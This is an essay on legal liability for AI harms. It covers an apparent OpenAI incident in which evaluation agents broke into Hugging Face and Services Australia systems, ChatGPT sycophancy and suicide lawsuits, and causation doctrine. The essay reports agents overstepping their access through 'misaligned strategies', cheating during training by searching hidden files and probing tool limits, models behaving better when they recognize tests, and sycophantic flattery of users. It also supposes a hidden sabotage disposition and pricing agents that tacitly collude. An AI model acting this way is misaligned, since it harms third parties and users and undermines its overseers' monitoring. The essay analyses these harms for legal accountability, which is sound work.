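Nearly twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and then at least another 29 to report it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and said it should have responded better. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in June, and in September it needed several days to confirm the vulnerability even after OpenAI had described it.

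Without the email, a lawsuit would have been practically impossible. A court can order a defendant to hand over its records, but usually only after someone has sued, and Services Australia had no reason to sue anyone. Many of the other organizations on OpenAI's list apparently had no reason to sue either. They depended on the company to keep the records, pay to search them and pass on what it found.

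Liability gives a company little reason to find its victims and tell them who harmed them. In Shavell's model, telling them raises the probability of suit, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would not pay half a million dollars a day for a search. OpenAI did pay, so other motives were evidently strong enough, at least while it was under intense public scrutiny. But it began the review only after Hugging Face had caught its agents. If the July intrusion had not happened or had gone unnoticed, Services Australia might still not know about the one in June.

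That sequence also suggests that pressure over visible failures can help address hidden ones. A traceable failure led OpenAI to look for untraced ones, and it found more than 100 cases worth reporting. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", the same term that Weil uses.

Despite the complexity of the models, OpenAI could still reconstruct, almost two months after the break-in, which task the agent had been working on, which system it had entered and what kinds of files it had read. That would give a claimant much of the evidence needed to prove factual cause. Reconstructing events from records would work less well for a chatbot that flatters its users. Its developer might have a perfect record of every conversation, but the record would not show that a user had kept a failing business open because of one of those conversations.

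Services Australia would have had a weak claim even with perfect tracing. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, so the agency probably lost mainly staff time and money spent on security. Negligence law rarely covers such purely economic losses.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

How these events are described matters for liability because a negligence claim needs a careless act by a person or company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". News reports often called the agents "rogue", and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described them as forming several "civilizations". Nguyen and co-authors object that such language hides management decisions. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reported a similar complaint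 from Patel's critics, who said he had drawn attention away from OpenAI's responsibility.

OpenAI's own reports contain plenty of evidence for this objection. The company trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, then tested it with certain safeguards switched off to measure its full abilities. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Staff let the run continue after the alert in June and restarted evaluations in July. Plaintiffs have since sued over the intrusion, and they would want to ask about each of these choices.

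OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This statement would be especially useful to the victims in proving factual cause, because OpenAI has conceded that an existing precaution would at least have flagged the incident. OpenAI could reply that it had to switch safeguards off to learn what the model could do. That is a reasonable argument for running such tests, but a weaker one for running them without adequate monitoring.

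The outside investigation covers the company's decisions in much less detail than the agents. OpenAI set the investigation's terms. According to Fortune, these limited it to roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared this to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the investigation of a crash. The Fortune article that quotes him calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

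Still, the phrase "misaligned strategies" is more than an excuse. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behavior without fully controlling it, and that the Hugging Face attack demonstrates both the responsibility and the lack of full control. OpenAI's training records support this, showing that complex cheating increased during one of the runs that produced the main model. The cheating included searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the model's tools, and further training reinforced it. The disposition had therefore left traces in OpenAI's records before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the company measured it only afterwards, using monitoring it had improved after learning from the incident.

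## Can anyone prove that an opaque trained model was defectively designed?

Training records like OpenAI's would be valuable evidence in a product liability suit, where the claimant has to show a defect in the product itself. If a car loses a wheel, an expert can show the court the broken part. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually, so it is less obvious what an expert would identify as the defect.

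### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide, rely partly on this idea, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits a chatbot case well because jurors can read the conversation and decide whether a product should talk to a boy that way, even if they don't know how the model produced the words.

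California's Supreme Court restricted the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to products whose safe performance jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that a model's behavior hundreds of messages into a conversation is a technical matter. That argument would be much stronger for a coding assistant that writes subtly weak encryption, since ordinary consumers have no expectations about encryption.

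The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Third Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability adopted this test for design defects. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiff therefore has to propose a feasible, safer version of the product.

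California is more generous to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can use either test, and under risk-utility only has to show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A plaintiff who cannot explain the model may lose for that reason in a state that follows the Restatement, but in California the developer would have to justify the design, even though it may not be able to explain the model either.

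### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Courts may soon have to apply these tests to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT during most of the events in the early lawsuits. Seven suits filed on one day in November 2025 claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). In one of them, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 23-year-old man allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

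On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raine family and the bank that sued over the killing of a user's mother opposed it. Murphy paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over.

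The plaintiffs who asked for coordination listed the features that they consider defective:

- a persistent memory that stored intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- heightened sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed users' emotions
- a tendency to prolong conversations
- round-the-clock availability that could displace human relationships

Only some of these are dispositions of the trained model. Memory and availability are ordinary product decisions, which a plaintiff can prove from design documents without examining the model's internals. Sycophancy is the hard case because it came out of training.

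Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceedings. In August he appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). There appears to be no ruling yet on whether GPT-4o was defective, and no public trial date. A federal court might reach a ruling or trial first. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a parallel strict-liability suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve every issue in it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

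Before reaching the defect question, Schulman may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees, the plaintiffs lose strict product liability, along with *Barker*'s rule that the company must justify its design, and can argue only negligence.

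Earlier decisions differ on whether software is a product. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California court found Facebook more like a service. That year, a federal court handling claims about teenagers' addiction to social media declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each challenged feature was a product. In California's coordinated *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. Commentators disagree about what the Florida federal court decided about chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question remained open. The court ruled before hearing any evidence,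 and the case then settled, so the ruling gives Schulman little to rely on either way.

Looking at each feature separately could hurt claims about dispositions, even though the approach seems sensible. A memory setting or an age check is easy to isolate, but a general tendency to agree with people shows up only in the model's words. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that such words are speech that its users have a constitutional right to receive. The court was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage.

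### A safer version of the same model

Plaintiffs outside California, and in practice often those within it, will want to show the jury a better design. For a trained model, that could be an earlier version, or the same model with different fine-tuning (further training that adjusts its behavior), an added filter, or a rule to refuse certain requests.

An earlier version of a model is an attractive alternative design because it already exists and people have used it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days and restored the previous version. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A person harmed by that update could point to the previous version as a strong alternative design,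 since OpenAI switched back to it. That would not help the Raine family, whose son died two weeks before the update, because they have to find fault with the version that OpenAI restored.

Different fine-tuning comes closest to correcting the disposition, but it is also the hardest alternative to demonstrate because someone has to do the training. An expert could retrain a small public model to be less sycophantic, but OpenAI would reply that this was a different product. Retraining GPT-4o itself would require the model, suitable data and a lot of computing power, so a plaintiff could probably do it only with OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

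A feasible alternative design is easier to show when it is a filter. The *Raine* complaint alleges that OpenAI already uses technology to block users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That is good evidence that a self-harm filter is feasible, though despair is harder to recognize than a request for song lyrics.

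The plaintiff must also show that the alternative design leaves the product useful. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a user in real danger, and a filter catches 90 percent of these but wrongly interrupts 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 900 dangerous ones and interrupt 9,990 harmless ones, or about eleven for every dangerous one caught. If an interruption means showing a helpline number, most juries would consider that worthwhile. If it means ending the conversation, the filter would also cut off nurses, novelists and people who find it helpful to talk. A blanket refusal rule has the same problem and does even less to separate harmless conversations from dangerous ones. A convincing expert would therefore test the original and alternative designs on the same conversations and report how often each gives dangerous answers and how often each refuses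 needlessly.

A plaintiff needs only one reasonable alternative design and will choose the one that is easiest to prove. That will often be a filter, which does not change the model's disposition.

### Thirty thousand conversations

Measuring a rare failure takes a surprising number of tests. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test runs all miss it is

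*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an expert who runs 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 63 percent with 10,000 runs and to 95 percent with about 30,000.

Such a failure happens often in public use even though it is rare in the laboratory. The plaintiffs' petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each user had only one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations would mean more than 70,000 failures a week.

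Proving that an alternative is safer takes many more runs than seeing the failure once. If the alternative halves the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the expert would need about 470,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Someone also has to grade those conversations. In 30,000 runs with 3 real failures, an automatic grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would raise about 30 false alarms, so people would have to check what it flagged.

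If the plaintiff has a transcript, an expert can load the victim's conversation up to the message before the harmful answer and have the model continue it many times. A failure that is very rare across all users may be frequent at that point. If it occurs in one continuation out of ten, 29 runs are enough to be 95 percent sure of seeing it at least once. The expert can also test an alternative design on the same conversation. This method does not work for a disposition that has not yet produced a known failure, because there is no transcript to start from.

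All of this requires the exact version of the model the victim used, with its hidden instructions, stored memories of the user and any filters around it. Once the developer withdraws a version, outsiders usually cannot run it. Plaintiffs would therefore want an early court order to preserve that version and let their experts test it. The petitioners argued for coordination partly because all eight of their cases concerned the same product "and even version". This may no longer hold for the larger group, because one newer suit concerns a 15-year-old's conversations in March and April 2026, and its lawyers may have to prove the defect separately for a later model.

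### Proof without a mechanism

Courts have long allowed some plaintiffs to win without identifying the specific defect. Under the malfunction doctrine, which the Third Restatement includes, a jury may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. If a new toaster explodes on its first use, the buyer does not have to show which wire was at fault.

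The doctrine would suit the stove fire but is less helpful with a chatbot, whose answers vary from one run to the next and are sometimes bad even when the developer has done everything reasonable. The company can also blame the user, for example by arguing that he deliberately bypassed the model's safeguards. And if the harmful answer looks like ordinary advice, such as a flattering opinion of a business plan, nothing has visibly malfunctioned.

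*Bookout v. Toyota*, which an Oklahoma jury decided in October 2013, is the best-known case about a hidden software fault. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry accelerated as she left a highway, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger. NASA engineers had already studied Toyota's electronic throttle system for federal regulators and found no cause for such accidents. Michael Barr, one of the plaintiffs' experts who spent months examining the source code, testified that a single flipped bit in memory could stop a task that helped control the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the backup systems would not reliably catch this. He could not show that the bit had flipped in Bookout's car, because the flip would have left no record. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

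*Bookout* shows that a plaintiff can succeed with a plausible mechanism and circumstantial evidence, without proving exactly what happened. But Barr could read human-written code and compare it with the industry's rules for safety-critical software. An expert can't do that with a model's weights, but could examine the developer's decisions, such as which behavior it rewarded in training, which data it removed and which tests it skipped. That might well be enough for the April 2025 update, since the company has already linked the flattery to a particular reward.

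Herbosch instead proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was, so the plaintiff would not need to show an alternative design. But every copy of a model shares the flaw, which normally makes it a design defect. Still, a developer that publishes a document describing how its model should behave has arguably stated its intended design, and misalignment departs from it.

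### What the developer's own evidence can add

The most useful evidence will often come from the developer. Evaluations, the tests that developers run before and after release, can show how often a model fails and when the company found out. Many developers summarize them in system cards, which they publish with a new model. But a company chooses what to test, and a system card usually describes the model at release, while the victim may have used a version several updates later. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well on the company's standard tests before release, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. A clean evaluation is also weak evidence if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

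Internal messages can show that staff saw the danger or proposed an alternative that managers rejected. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers thought the updated model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because the measurements and most users' reactions were favorable. A message reporting such a concern would be strong evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of a defect, because a tester's unease doesn't establish how often the model does harm. If the misalignment was hidden from staff, there may be no such messages.

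Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could eventually provide something closer to Barr's testimony. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that when such a system acts, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it makes its choices (quoted in National Law Review). The tools have improved since then. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity that track sycophancy in two small public models, and they could make the models more or less sycophantic by adjusting these patterns. An expert with access to GPT-4o might use a similar method to argue that the disposition was present and that OpenAI could have reduced it. It would be much harder to show that the pattern produced a particular sentence to a particular user. California courts also require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted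 among specialists, which could keep the most recent methods from a jury for some time.

### Is the black box really the obstacle?

Abraham and Sharkey count the design-defect test among the objective standards that avoid the black-box problem, because it depends on outcomes. They think it is harder to choose the right rule for each use of AI, because treating all of it as a product, or all of it as a service, would usually be unworkable. Sharkey had earlier argued in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that product liability could cope with systems that keep learning and changing. A Jotwell review of Sharkey's work explains that opacity matters less on this view because the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and a court can often identify that party without knowing why the model failed.

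Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars have concluded that AI's opacity will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. He disputes their argument that this justifies strict liability. National Law Review similarly suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may not fit models, because no specific programming produces a specific answer.

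Opacity can also hurt the defense. An article from CLM, an association for insurance and litigation professionals, warns that plaintiffs can point to the injury and argue that the company sold something it could not predict or explain. Some have begun to claim that inexplicability is itself a design defect, which seems too broad because it would make every large language model defective, including those safer than the alternatives. But the underlying tactic could work well in front of a jury, especially under *Barker*.

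Abraham and Sharkey have the better argument when there is a shocking outcome. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicide is powerful evidence of a defect, whatever happened inside the model, and the plaintiff may find it harder to prove causation, which OpenAI disputes in *Raine*. Their argument helps much less with hidden misalignment, because their test relies on an outcome and hidden misalignment may not have produced one.

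### A disposition that has never misfired

A harmful disposition can, in principle, be a design defect. Courts judge a design as it was when the company sold the product, so the flaw must already exist then, as a badly designed fuel tank is defective before anyone hits the car. If a developer's tests showed that its model would sabotage a user's work under certain conditions, and a feasible change in training would have prevented this, the model could meet the Restatement's definition of a design defect on the day of release.

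American law would still give nobody a tort claim until the sabotage happened. In a 2002 case about Firestone tires, most of which had never failed, the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote, "No injury, no tort". The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Boston Scientific* (2015), which concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups with an unusually high risk of failure. It held that a device could be defective because it belonged to such a group, without proof that the device itself was faulty, and that the maker might have to pay for surgery to replace it. This reasoning fits AI models well, since all copies of a version share the same weights and a failure in one is evidence about the rest. The comparison is limited, however, because the patients had undergone operations and the risk had already been discovered.

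Nobody has proved a design defect in a case of hidden misalignment. The Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, so if reasonable testing would have missed a disposition, a court could find that the design was not defective even after the model had hurt someone. What the developer could have found also depends partly on how hard the industry has been looking. Herbosch's approach might avoid a finding of no defect, because a manufacturing defect does not depend on what the maker could have foreseen.

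## How do courts assign cause when a harm has several possible sources?

A plaintiff who proves that a model was defective must still show that the defect caused the injury. This is easy for the stove fire but much harder when the same harm also happens to people who never used the product, or when several companies' systems contributed to it. Most of the law on such cases concerns drugs, chemicals and asbestos. It distinguishes general causation (whether a product can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's harm).

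### When a plaintiff has only statistics

Suppose that a share *r₀* of people suffer some harm in a year without using a product, and a larger share *r₁* of its users do. The relative risk, RR, is *r₁ / r₀*. Among the users who suffer the harm, the fraction who would have escaped it without the product is

*(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (RR − 1) / RR*.

If a court knows nothing about a user beyond group data, the probability of causation at a relative risk of 2 is exactly 50 percent. Since a civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more probable than not, courts that rely on group data often look for a relative risk above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), for example, the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk.

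The formula can overstate a chatbot's effect if it relies on a simple comparison and people who are already unwell use the chatbot more than others do. It can also understate the effect because it doesn't count people who would have suffered the same harm eventually but suffered it sooner because of the product.

California judges are fairly lenient about the evidence for general causation. When Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court decided in September 2025 which experts could testify that social media harms children, she relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024). The trial judge in *Garner* had excluded experts who linked a railway worker's lymphoma to diesel exhaust, because no published study had established that particular link. The appeal court reversed the decision. It reasoned that population studies show only an association, so an expert has to use judgment to infer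 a cause, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose just because the research is unfinished. But in an earlier case about a diabetes drug, another appeal court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had relied on a single study, which itself noted that its result might be a false positive.

### A thousand victims and no winner

Suppose a certain kind of mental health crisis affects 2 in 100,000 people a year in general, but 3 in 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users. That makes 3,000 cases a year among users. About 2,000 would have happened anyway, and the chatbot caused the other 1,000. The relative risk is 1.5, so each claimant's probability of causation is 33 percent. If the claimants have only statistics, none of the 3,000 can win, and the company pays nothing for the 1,000 injuries it caused.

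If the risk had risen to 5 in 100,000 instead, there would be 5,000 cases, each with a 60 percent probability of causation. All 5,000 claimants could recover full damages, although the chatbot had caused only 3,000 of the injuries.

A claimant can raise her 33 percent probability of causation with evidence about her own case. If her doctors can rule out causes that account for three quarters of ordinary cases, that raises it to 67 percent. But this requires a good medical history and a condition whose other causes doctors understand.

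*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) explains the distinction behind this result. An act is a prospective cause of a harm if it makes the harm more likely, and a retrospective cause if the harm would not have happened without it (a but-for cause). The chatbot is a prospective cause for every user but a retrospective cause for only 1,000 of them, and nobody knows which 1,000. Economic models of deterrence need only prospective causation, whereas tort law requires retrospective causation.

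The two possible errors also affect safety differently. A company that pays too little takes too little care, as in Shavell's model. But Ben-Shahar reports that under strict liability, a company that must pay for harms it could not have prevented will not take excessive care, although it may withdraw a useful product. The relative-risk threshold of 2 creates a further problem, because a company that lowers the relative risk from 2.1 to 1.9 reduces its liability from far too much to nothing, and then has no legal reason to lower the risk further.

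Someone also has to detect the effect. Researchers would need to follow about 4 million users and 4 million similar non-users for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 in 100,000 at the usual 5 percent significance level. The developer could perhaps run such a study, but an injured user could not.

### Substantial factors and bidding agents

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a test that the state's Supreme Court adopted in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The conduct need not be the only factor. An optional sentence in the state's model jury instruction adds a but-for requirement, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The substantial-factor test differs most from but-for causation when several causes overlap, as when two fires merge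 and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

AI agents could easily produce overlapping causes. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that the main challenge in assigning liability for AI is that the causal links between human conduct and harm run through many parties. Price-setting algorithms are a good test case. In a 2020 study of simulated markets, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and to answer a rival's price cut with temporary cuts of their own.

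Suppose five power companies sell electricity to a city by auction, and each uses its own AI agent to bid. The city needs any three of the five plants and pays all three the highest bid it accepts. In a competitive market everyone would bid $50, but the agents have all learned to bid $60. If one agent had bid $50 on a given day, the city would still have needed two plants that bid $60, so it would have paid all three $60. So no single agent is a but-for cause of the overcharge.

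The Third Restatement would probably help the city, because it treats an act as a factual cause if the act belonged to a set of acts that was enough to produce the harm. Any three of the high bids were enough, so each agent's bid belongs to such a set. The city's claim could still fail because negligence law rarely covers purely economic losses, antitrust law usually requires an agreement between the companies, and each company might show that its agent had behaved well when tested alone.

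### The 2026 social media verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial-factor test to a harm with many possible causes. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that using Instagram and YouTube from an early age had addicted her and worsened her depression. TikTok and Snap were also defendants but settled before the trial.

Meta and Google had tried to end the case before trial by disputing causation. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) records their argument that any harm came from other people's posts, for which federal law generally protects platforms. Judge Kuhl answered that K.G.M. had testified to harm from design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and that an expert was prepared to say such features could cause it. She agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" and left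 them to the jury.

At the trial, the companies emphasized K.G.M.'s life at home, citing medical records that described emotional and physical abuse, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). K.G.M.'s lawyer replied that she would not have mentioned her heavy use because she feared losing her phone (Huamani and Ortutay, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson said that the jury only had to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram", which is the but-for test. Her lawyer held up a cupcake and told the jury that the small amount of baking soda in it was a substantial factor in making it rise.

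The jury found for K.G.M. after nine days. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) shows that jurors found that Meta's negligent design and its failure to warn were both substantial factors in her harm. The vote was 10 to 2, according to MLex, and she needed nine votes. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

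The *Verdict Form* for damages required the percentages for the two companies to add up to 100. It had no line for the plaintiff's family, for TikTok and Snap, or for illness she would have had anyway. The jurors may have allowed for these factors when they settled on $3 million, but they did not have to assign a number to any of them. A plaintiff with a sympathetic history and a credible expert can therefore win without showing that the product doubled her risk.

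The verdict may be overturned. Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June, as Insurance Journal reported in *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), but Meta appealed the following month. A jury verdict also sets no precedent for other courts. The second such trial in Los Angeles ended during jury selection when Snap settled with two plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. K.G.M. also knew which apps she had used and believed they had hurt her, which would not be true of most people who had received subtly bad advice from a chatbot.

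### The dispute over Adam Raine's death

OpenAI's defense in *Raine* resembles Meta's. In November 2025 it told the court that a full reading of the 16-year-old's chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he first used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Gizmodo reports that the company also blamed him for breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission and bypassing its safety measures. In California, a victim's own fault normally reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

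The family relies on the same chat history. By its count, which Fortune (2025) reports, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The 100 referrals are ambiguous evidence. They suggest that he was often encouraged to seek help and did not respond, so more referrals might not have saved him. But they also show that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. His earlier suicidal thoughts are ambiguous too, since a chatbot's replies may matter most to a vulnerable person.

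OpenAI could also argue that the suicide was an intervening act that broke the causal chain, as courts traditionally held. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant whose negligence drives someone to suicide is liable if the victim acted on an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have resisted. The rule is different if the defendant meant to cause serious distress.

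Modern doctrine is less favorable to defendants. Under the Third Restatement, an intervening act does not end liability if it is one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. If the wrong was failing to protect suicidal users, suicide is one of those risks. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Corr v. IBC Vehicles* (2008) that an employer was liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident at its factory. The Raine family has a good answer to the intervening-act defense, but it still has to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the suicide.

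### When nobody knows which company did it

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies made DES, and after so many years she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

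Lior argues that market-share liability would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms will take years to appear. It would also encourage companies to keep track of what they release. But as she acknowledges, courts have rarely applied the doctrine beyond DES, although Wisconsin extended a version of it to lead paint. Courts usually require the products to be interchangeable.

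AI models are much less alike than DES pills, which all makers produced to the same formula. Suppose that two developers each have half the market for coding assistants, and one company's model writes insecure code ten times as often as the other's. If nobody can tell which assistant wrote a faulty program, market-share liability makes each company pay half, so the better developer gets little credit for its care even though the worse model caused 91 percent of the harm. The doctrine also doesn't help the 3,000 people in the chatbot example, who must show that any chatbot caused their crisis. The city in the auction example already knows which five companies took part, so market shares would only help divide the damages among them.

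British courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had wrongly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and medical science could not show whose fibers had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased a worker's risk of the disease. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

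In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld full compensation for a woman's mesothelioma even though a factory had increased her risk by only 18 percent over the background level. The probability that the factory caused her disease was therefore about 15 percent, far below what the ordinary rule requires.

If the same rule applied to the chatbot, all 3,000 claimants would recover in full and the company would pay for three times the harm it caused. That is unlikely, because British judges have kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was the cause, and *Fairchild* did not overrule that decision. A mental health crisis that might come from a chatbot,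 a bereavement or an inherited illness looks much more like *Wilsher*. *Fairchild* would also add little in the auction case, because it is clear whose agents made the bids.

### Paying for part of the harm

The loss-of-chance doctrine lets courts compensate someone who probably would have been hurt anyway. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor negligently failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5 percent chance of survival at the time, so the doctor had probably not caused the death. The state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5 percent of the full damages for the death, treating the lost chance as the injury.

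This could help a user whom a flattering chatbot had talked out of seeing a doctor, but American courts have mostly limited the doctrine to medical malpractice. A California appeal court rejected it even there in *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), as did the House of Lords in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). The doctrine has no obvious use in the auction, because the city certainly paid too much.

Proportional liability applies the same arithmetic generally. A defendant pays each claimant the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation, even when that probability is below 50 percent. In the chatbot example, each of the 3,000 claimants would receive a third of their loss, and the company would pay the equivalent of 1,000 injuries, the number it caused. This is clearly better for deterrence than the threshold. It is less satisfactory as compensation, because the 1,000 people the chatbot harmed get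 only a third of what they lost, while 2,000 others get money for injuries it did not cause. It also increases the number of small claims, each of which needs a lawyer and an expert.

The Dutch Supreme Court accepted proportional liability in 2006 for a smoker with lung cancer whose employer had exposed him to asbestos, but American courts have not generally adopted it. Proportional liability depends on someone having measured the relative risk, and it gives no clear answer for the auction. Removing any one agent would have saved the city nothing, so a court that measured contributions this way would assign zero to each of the five companies, although together they caused the whole overcharge. Legislatures can instead create a presumption of causation, which shifts the burden of proof to the company being sued.

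### Running the model again

In one respect, causation should be easier to prove for AI than for asbestos or DES. An expert with a preserved model can rerun the victim's conversation with one factor changed, whereas no one can rerun a worker's career without the asbestos. Suppose the harmful answer appears in 300 of 1,000 reruns with the original model, and in 20 of 1,000 after the expert switches off the model's memory of earlier conversations. The relative risk is 15, so the probability that the memory feature caused the answer is about 93 percent.

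Reruns could also help the city. An expert could put all five bidding agents into a simulated auction, replace one with a program that always bids $50, and let the other four adapt. If the other four kept bidding $60, the replaced agent would not be a but-for cause. But if they reacted as Calvano's algorithms did and started a price war, that one agent would have been necessary for the whole overcharge. The same might be true of each of the others. The court would then have five but-for causes and would still need a rule for dividing the damages. The expert would also need all five companies to have kept the right versions of their agents.

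Rerunning the chatbot cannot show how the user would have responded to a different answer, because there is no preserved copy of the user to test. The user might have put the phone down, asked again or gone ahead anyway. If a jury accepts the 93 percent figure and thinks a different answer had a 50 percent chance of changing what the user did, the combined probability is about 47 percent, and the claim fails.

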